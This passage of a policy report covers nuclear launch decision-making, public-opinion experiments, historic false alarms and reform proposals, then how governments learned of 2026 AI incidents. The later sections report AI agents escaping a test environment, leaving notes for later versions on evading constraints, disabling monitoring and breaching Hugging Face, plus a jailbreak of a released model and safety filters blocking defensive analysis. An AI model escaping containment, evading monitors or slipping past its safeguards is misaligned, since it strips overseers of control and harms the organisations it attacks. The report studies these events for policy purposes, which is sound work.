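| US employees likely to advise a nuclear strike | 34% | 57% |
| UK employees likely to advise one | 26% | 42% |
| MPs likely to advise one | 19% | 35% |
| US employees who thought the president would prefer one | 48% | 67% |
| UK employees who thought the prime minister would | 37% | 59% |
| MPs who thought the prime minister would | 23% | 36% |

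Public opinion clearly changed the advice given by both groups of government employees. The result for MPs narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). With roughly 50 MPs in each group, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a rise of about 33 percentage points. The evidence for an effect on MPs' predictions about the prime minister was weaker still (p = 0.377).

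The effects are similar in size to those in studies of conventional force. Learning that the public supported military action raised support for it by 16 points among members of Israel's parliament considering strikes on Lebanon, and by 15 points among American officers considering operations in Somalia. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups. This suggests that public opposition can restrain advisers and public support can encourage them.

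Public opinion mattered less after an adversary had used nuclear weapons. In a scenario where North Korea struck a carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan with nuclear weapons, public support raised the share of participants likely to advise nuclear retaliation by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Participants were also more willing to use nuclear weapons in this scenario than against Iran. They may have cared more about destroying North Korea's remaining weapons than about domestic politics.

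The experiment probably overstates how much a poll would affect real advice. Participants read a short memorandum in which public opinion was one of the few facts, and the gap between 81% support and 81% opposition is far larger than a president would usually face. The government employees signed up through an online research platform and were not the officials who would advise a president. A poll might still influence the president more than an adviser, because the president has to face voters.

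Public opinion also affected how seriously participants took another country's threat. In a third scenario, Pakistan uses four tactical nuclear weapons against Indian forces despite a warning of nuclear retaliation. Participants were 13 to 25 points more likely to expect India to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the Indian public supported doing so. A public that favours nuclear use can therefore make a leader's threats more credible abroad, but it also makes it harder for the leader to back down if a threat fails.

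## How a nuclear launch decision is made in minutes

US procedure lets the president order a nuclear strike even if everyone in the room objects, so advisers can restrain the president only if the president listens to them. After a warning of incoming missiles, the president may have only a few minutes to ask for advice.

### From detection to launch

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, spent decades studying how a nuclear launch order would work. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the sequence for responding to a Russian missile attack.

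| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the strike options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles and the teams confirm the attack |
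| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and authenticates the order |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The warning teams work at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado. Welna (2017) reported that the Colorado team has three minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Advisers join the president's call if officers can reach them. Blair writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in some exercises and real incidents no advisers joined, which left the president alone on the call with the head of Strategic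 Command.

A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing a book of prepared strikes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that Jimmy Carter found the original plans too dense to use quickly, so officials reduced them to a short menu. The president can ask for a new plan, but in a crisis planners would have time to prepare only a small strike.

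The president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove their identity. This code does not arm any weapons. The war room then sends a message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them all, even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

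In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide. Detection, assessment and briefing take the first ten minutes, and the first missiles launch about five minutes after the president decides. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile fired from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. The steps before and after the decision would take all of that time, so officers would have to rush the assessment or the briefing to give the president any time to decide.

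US submarines could still fire after the first Russian warheads had landed, but an attack might cut the president's communications with them.

### Why one person decides

Sole authority began as a way to control generals. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and Knight-Boyle finds little sign that President Truman took part in issuing it. Truman took control of any further use that August. In 1948 the National Security Council put in writing that the decision was the president's. The argument that only one person could decide fast enough became prominent later, when the Soviet Union could strike with little warning.

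The US Constitution does not directly settle who can order a nuclear launch. It gives Congress the power to declare war and make rules for the armed forces, but makes the president their commander in chief (Brookings, 2020). In practice, neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's lawful launch order.

Officers must refuse an unlawful launch order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, he would first have asked why they were having the conversation. This protection depends on a few senior officers, because launch crews underground cannot know why an order was given. Blair points out that the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, too fast for Strategic Command to stop it.

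Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, doubts that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim. He worries more about an erratic president during a war, when a legal justification is easier to find and the president may be tempted to take a large risk in the hope of reversing a losing position.

Senior officials have occasionally tried to add a check. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any launch order. Neither instruction could have legally blocked an order, and both relied on officers to put an informal request ahead of the president's command.

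### The pressure to launch on warning

A US president does not have to launch on warning. The Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that US forces could absorb a first strike and still respond. Yet Blair (2007) described the process in both the United States and Russia as "going to war by checklist", with most steps close to automatic. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said the military had never accepted in practice that it might have to wait for the first warheads to land, and had built procedures that pushed the president towards launching. Most players in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation also launched.

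Weaver replies that the pressure is greatest in a surprise attack. During a crisis, the United States would send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so losing the silos would matter less. But an adversary could take those movements for preparations to strike, so they might give the president more time but also make an attack more likely.

### Britain, France and India

Other nuclear democracies also leave the decision to very few people, but plan to take it more slowly. According to van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's orders, which the captains open after a nuclear attack on Britain. In France, the president decides and two military officials verify the order. France also appears to have arranged for an unelected official, whose name is secret, to take over in a war.

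India gives the decision to a political council chaired by the prime minister. It plans to retaliate after a delay, which would allow time to reassemble a government. Britain relies on submarines, and France on submarines and aircraft, so neither has missiles in silos that an attack could destroy. Their main reason to decide quickly is that an attack might kill the leaders who could authorise a response.

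### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

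On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar was putting random digits into a missile count that should have been zero. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers noticed that the displays did not match and that the sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

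On 26 September 1983, weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alarm as false, partly because he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. Petrov later said he had waited 23 minutes to be sure.

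On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a Norwegian research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was, since Russia's relations with the West were good at the time.

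People caught the mistake each time, but that is only weak evidence that they always will. If the chance of failure in such an incident were one in five, four successes in a row would still happen about 41% of the time. Blair says even the worst Cold War alarms never reached a US president. By 2018, however, officers had notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times, because there were more missile launches to track and they had to raise the alarm earlier. Some new weapons are also harder to assess. A hypersonic glider can change course after release, so warning teams cannot predict its target.

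### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack, *A*, after a warning, *W*:

$$P(A \mid W) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.01$$

In 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

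If a second sensor of the same quality is added and its errors are independent of the first's, both would detect about 980 of the attacks, but only about 100 of the false alarms would set off both. When both go off, the probability of an attack is 980 out of 1,080, or about 91%. In the earlier illustration of a missile warning, an immediate launch began to make sense at roughly that probability.

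The US warning system compares data from two sources that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. But the radars detect an incoming missile only about ten minutes after launch, when the president has already heard the first briefing, so a president who decided immediately would be relying on satellite data alone.

Agreement between two sensors is much weaker evidence of an attack if the same fault can trigger both. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second. Both sensors would then give a false alarm about 10,000 times, and the chance of an attack when they agree would be only 9%. If the cause were shared in one case in a hundred, the chance would be 47%.

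In 1979 and 1980 the faults lay in equipment that handled the data after the sensors had collected it, so a screen could show sensors agreeing when they had detected nothing. Officers discovered the error by checking the sensors directly. A hacker who got into the same equipment could cause the same kind of fault on purpose.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm implies about a 50% chance that missiles are coming. It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but crises also bring more missile tests and military movements that sensors can misread. An officer who accounts for the higher chance of an attack but not the higher chance of a false alarm will be too confident that the attack is real.

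### Whether a democracy can control nuclear weapons

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl framed the dispute as one between democracy and guardianship, meaning rule by people who claim superior knowledge. He objected to guardianship because nuclear policy also depends on moral choices, such as how many lives to risk for an ally, and strategists' greater knowledge of missiles and radars gives them no special right to make those choices.

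In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons take away the public's power to withhold consent to war, and that the American arrangement for launching them violates the Constitution. To fight a conventional war, a government needs legislators to approve it and large numbers of people to serve, and they can refuse. A nuclear strike needs only a few officers and is over before anyone else can object.

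van Buuren separates the limits on democracy that governments choose from those that come with the weapons. Many are chosen. A rapid decision by one person is necessary only for retaliation, and only if a government insists on retaliating before it can reassemble its leaders. For first use there is usually more time; in 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide on it after a Soviet attack on Europe. Secrecy is partly a choice too, since US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

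Whatever a government did, voters still could not reverse a launch, and a nuclear war might destroy the courts and elections through which they could punish the person responsible. People in other countries would die without having had a vote. Van Buuren therefore considers nuclear weapons incompatible with democracy, but argues that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic.

The point about foreigners is the least specific to nuclear weapons, because conventional wars and carbon emissions also harm people who cannot vote on them. The irreversibility of a launch is harder to answer. Voters cannot give informed consent in advance by electing a president who has explained when he or she would use the weapons, because a president who wants to deter an enemy has reason to sound willing even if unwilling.

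Defenders of the present system argue that fast, unified command prevents nuclear war. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) concluded that the ability to launch promptly complicates an adversary's plans and makes an attack less likely. They accept that haste increases the risk of miscalculation. An elected president also has a better democratic claim to the decision than a general.

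A slower launch decision is dangerous if only a certain and immediate response deters an attacker. But if the possibility of retaliation is enough, as Thomas Schelling and Kenneth Waltz suggested, submarines that can wait for months already provide it. It is hard to tell from history which view is right, because nobody knows which attacks would have happened without the threat of retaliation.

### Testing the reforms

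The main proposals deal with different dangers, and most were designed for a president who wants to strike first.

| Reform | During a 30-minute warning | Before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Second official's consent | Possible only if the official is already on the line | Workable |
| Consultation with congressional leaders | Too slow | Workable |
| Authorisation by Congress | Too slow | Workable unless an attack seems imminent |
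| End to launch on warning | Applies directly | No effect |

The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defense secretary confirm that a launch order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. They exempt cases of enemy attack, which is sensible because advisers sometimes fail to join the call. Knight-Boyle objects that a veto would give unelected officials power over an elected president and might be unconstitutional. The officials' judgement may also not be independent, because presidents choose them and can dismiss them.

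Consulting congressional leaders would bring in people whom the president cannot fire. Blair suggests briefing them regularly on war plans so that they would already know the options in a crisis. Because the president could ignore their advice, this reform is easier to reconcile with the Constitution but weaker as a safeguard. It would still slow an impulsive order and let the leaders alert the rest of Congress.

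Requiring Congress to authorise first use would be a much stronger check. Supporters say that a nuclear first strike starts a war, which is for Congress to decide. The requirement would be harder to apply during a war already under way, when a court might side with the commander in chief, or when an attack looks imminent. An exception for imminent attacks would let a president bypass Congress by claiming that one is coming, but without an exception the country may have to wait for a vote while an enemy fuels its missiles. Allies who rely on American protection may also worry that Congress would refuse.

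Only ending launch on warning addresses the risk that a president will believe a false alarm and launch missiles in response. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert, and Blair would scrap them altogether. Weaver objects to taking them off alert because their guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart. Weaver also argues that in a crisis both sides might race to put missiles back on alert, and the side that finished first could be tempted to attack.

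Both objections concern switching the missiles off. A president could instead leave them running and forbid any launch until a nuclear explosion confirmed the attack. That rule would be easy to reverse, but it would risk losing up to 400 silo missiles. Another proposal, "decide under attack", would let the president order retaliation at once but delay its execution until a set hour. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this proposal because of concerns about deterrence and reassuring allies.

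Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt launch and would rather gain time through measures such as better warning, regular training for advisers and communications that can survive an attack. These measures would help no matter which side is right about deterrence. Missile defences could also give a president more time, but a rival could respond by building enough missiles to overwhelm them.

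### Bills and arguments in 2026

Several bills before Congress in 2025 and 2026 would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons, but none would end launch on warning. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would require congressional authorisation, and the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require the defense secretary to certify that an order is valid and legal. Two others would declare a no-first-use policy. The mildest, H.R. 8902, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress has not declared war.

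The argument became more urgent on 7 April 2026, when Trump wrote during the Iran war that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Later that month, a former CIA officer claimed that a general had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called this false, and nobody has produced evidence for it. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* points out that the claim also conflicts with the launch procedure, which gives no general a veto.

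In a June Los Angeles Times article, two former White House officials, Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, called for a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. They would allow exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack. About 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but Dumbacher notes that few members of Congress have signed on to the bills.

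The Democrats' victory in the midterms may give the sponsors a better chance. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto the bills if they pass, and an override would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Keeping a human in control of AI

In 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the risk of a machine launching them by itself. But AI could also influence the decision before anyone gives an order, for instance by classifying a satellite image or, at minute four, recommending how much confidence to place in a warning. If the AI is wrong, a human could order a launch because of its mistake.

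Dumbacher thinks the main danger is false information entering the warning system. Good training data are hard to produce, since no country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data could also become a single point of failure for both, like the computers in 1979. Officers would need access to the original readings, and should never count the system's conclusion as a second independent source.

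The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human authority into operational safeguards. For AI in and around nuclear systems, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, logs that investigators can check, and tests of how people behave when working with the system.

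Those tests could show whether the human makes any difference. Trainers could insert simulated false alarms into exercises and count how many the operators reject. In the example above, if an operator accepted every real warning and rejected half the false ones, the probability that an accepted warning was real would rise from 1% to only about 2%. If the operator rejected 99% of the false ones, it would rise to about 50%. Few people could do that in three minutes unless they understood how the system fails, as Petrov partly did.

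AI might also give people more time to think. If it shortened the assessment by two minutes without adding errors, and commanders did not use those minutes to launch earlier, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. If the officers still had doubts at the deadline, the system would have to leave the missiles in their silos.

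## How quickly governments learned of and acted on AI incidents

US satellites detect a Russian missile within about a minute of its launch, but the government has no comparable sensor for an AI agent that escapes from a test. Officials usually learn of an escape from the company that built the agent or from whoever it attacked. In 2026, this took from a few days to nearly three months.

### The Hugging Face breach

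OpenAI's agents tried to leave their isolated test environment around 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI therefore had about two days to prevent the attack, or more if it had acted on earlier signs. Sources told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. They also described disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also dates the first signs to well before the attack.

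Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. By the time it published a notice on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports that on 23 July a White House official told reporters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns the same day.

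OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team discovered the activity. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relays Reuters' report that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. Both accounts can be true, since the team could have discovered the activity itself, but late. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained several inaccuracies, but did not identify any.

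The delay mattered because the agents were still active. They had also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Axios reports that on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, they found another weakness in the machines running their test.

Hugging Face also had trouble interpreting the attack. Its staff tried to use frontier AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters, which are meant to stop attackers, blocked the work because it involved attack code. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but the filters probably delayed their analysis. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the usual restrictions.

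### Incidents that took months to come out

Governments took longer to learn of other incidents. On 18 June an OpenAI system reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by about half in those 84 days.

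On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing. An incident at Google also reportedly became public only months after it happened.

The table gives the known dates, with the number of days since each event began in brackets. It includes the discovery in June of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which led the US government to restrict two models. For that case, the count starts from the model's release.

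| Case | Event began | Developer knew | Government told | Public told | First known official step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | About 20 July (9) | By 16 July, by Hugging Face (5) | Attack: 16 July (5); OpenAI's role: 21 July (10) | White House monitoring, by 23 July (12) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September (84) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (91–120) | Unknown |
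| Fable 5 bypass | 9 June | By 11 June (2) | 11 June, by Amazon (2) | 12 June (3) | Export controls, 12 June (3) |

In the two fastest cases, the government heard from somebody other than the developer. Hugging Face was the victim and wanted help, and Amazon had tested Anthropic's model. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed. If other incidents are still secret, the true delays are longer.

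Because the dates are unknown, the cause of the delay is also unclear. OpenAI may have known about the Medicare access for weeks and kept quiet, or it may have discovered the access in September and told Australia within hours. A duty to report incidents would help in the first case, but in the second OpenAI would have needed better monitoring. Anthropic disclosed nine days after OpenAI, and it is similarly unclear whether it already knew or had only just found out. The attack on Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records.

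### Why governments depend on developers

Most of the evidence about an escaped agent is in the developer's logs. Hugging Face could see what the attackers did on its servers, but could not see that the attackers came from an OpenAI test. Investigators can demand a company's records only once they know which company to ask.

Outside reviewers also depend on what a developer lets them examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate its agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the escape and the attack, but not the warning signs of earlier weeks or the week in which OpenAI had not yet recognised the agents as its own.

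Developers have reasons to delay disclosing incidents. OpenAI's executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing when the agents escaped, and such an incident could deter investors. There is no evidence that this slowed the disclosure, which came about a day after the two companies first spoke. But a government that relies on voluntary notice has to trust that the next company will be as prompt, even if no victim has already gone public.

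The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives ministers some independent knowledge of AI models. Before the launch of Fable 5, AISI, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. AISI also measures how well models carry out long attacks on simulated networks. In its July disclosure, OpenAI cited one of these evaluations as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex, multi-step attacks. It added that the Hugging Face incident implied these abilities carry over to real systems.

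Governments can use tests like these to learn that models are now able to break into well-defended networks, which is a good reason to fund a response team or press companies for stronger containment. But the tests do not detect actual incidents, such as an agent escaping.

AISI also needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, although it can test open-weight models without permission. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An institute that tests models shortly before launch would probably not have seen it.

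### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June 2026. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that it should have refused to look for, and they told Anthropic.

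The government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

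Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood from officials that the reason was the bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, does that kind of assessment.

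Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter refuses harmless coding requests more often. Training it took much longer than 90 minutes, even with the government's help, so withdrawal was probably the only way to meet the original demand.

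The shutdown probably prevented little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. If so, anyone barred from Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere. The action rule counts only the harm that a measure averts, which here would be close to nothing.

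Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, but it says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Officials knew less on 12 June, and suspending access is easy to reverse, so stopping the models for a few days was defensible on weak evidence. The rest of the 18 days is harder to defend, because Anthropic had already made a first comparison with other models by the evening of the order, and the government could have checked it quickly.

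### A law made for another purpose

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

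The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. It has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

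Lutnick also read the law as covering AI models themselves, which the department had never before treated as controlled technology. He counted using a model over the internet as an export, although the department's export control bureau had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now. Mayer Brown does find a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do.

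Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". It might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have sometimes treated published code as speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on these questions, so the government could use the same power again without its legality having been tested.

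### Whether the order shows that governments can act quickly

The executive went from Jassy's warning to a shutdown in about a day, far faster than any legislature could have passed a law. The British government took ten days to order a lockdown after its scientists revised their estimate of Covid cases, although that was a far larger decision.

The one-day response overstates how quickly the government could respond to a wholly new danger, because officials had done much of the interpreting and some of the deciding before Jassy called. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China, to the list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos.

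The order was also quick because few people had to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. If the departments had reviewed the order, they might have asked whether other models could do the same things as Fable 5, but the review might also have taken weeks.

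Anthropic's cooperation also helped, since it obeyed the order within five hours despite disagreeing with it. If it had gone to court and kept the models running, the government would have had to defend its new reading of the law. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the administration's side called export controls "a last resort" after hours of talks. A source close to Anthropic said the company had no warning before Friday that officials considered Fable 5 a threat.

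Using an export law had drawbacks that a law written for dangerous AI could have avoided. The restriction depended on who was using the model rather than what they used it for. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving every American customer, including criminals, while shutting out a Canadian hospital trying to secure its network. Restricting foreign customers also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month, because they were already running inside an American company's test.

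A private order without published criteria also invites suspicion about motives. The administration had already fought Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that the order led some to speculate that the government was singling Anthropic out. The administration may have acted in good faith, but other developers could not tell from the order what would lead the government to issue one against them.

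Even so, the order changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to use if they stay out of the government's voluntary scheme. The threat of using a power can be effective even if its legality is doubtful, because a company may find it cheaper to comply than to sue.

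The evidence supports the limited conclusion that the US executive can stop public access to a model within a day if it already suspects the developer and the developer obeys. The executive has not shown that it can choose the right target that quickly, or that it could deal with an AI agent that has already escaped. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical evidence.

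### Who leads the federal response

Ten days before the Fable order, on 2 June, Trump had issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The same month he issued a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in national security. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the two documents divide the work:

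| Body | Main task |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and prioritises repairs |
| NSA | Decides which models the voluntary scheme covers, and helps companies protect them |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Directs the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies and helps other organisations get defensive tools |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on nearly every step of the executive order |
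| Director of National Intelligence | Leads intelligence work on foreign AI |

Treasury, the NSA and CISA also share the job of building a classified test of models' cyber abilities. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the leading developers, is only consulted. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency rather than an intelligence service should evaluate models. A civilian office can usually publish more of its findings, but the NSA knows more about how foreign states attack networks.

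Neither document gives a role to the export control bureau, which took the government's most forceful action on an AI risk before the end of the month. The scheme also would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it applies to models that a developer is about to release, and one of the attacking models was for internal use only. The FBI leads investigations of cyber intrusions, but it normally begins after someone reports one.

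In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new body called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton is now the closest thing to a single leader of the federal response. Such a leader could have given Anthropic one point of contact in June, when its chief executive was dealing with the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director at once.

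But the appointment does not by itself transfer any legal powers. The Commerce Department still controls exports, and the FBI still investigates intrusions. A director of national intelligence is well placed to learn about foreign AI programmes but does not automatically learn of tests at American companies. Congress may demand more information about such tests starting in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

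The agencies that would do the practical work are short of staff. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director had a few dozen staff and had recently lost some who worked on AI. CISA had its third acting director and had lost about a third of its workforce in a year.

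## How long AI laws take, and what emergency powers they give

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to stop Anthropic's models because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create that power, but neither has become law. Elsewhere, AI laws have taken between one year and more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement.

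### From proposal to enforcement

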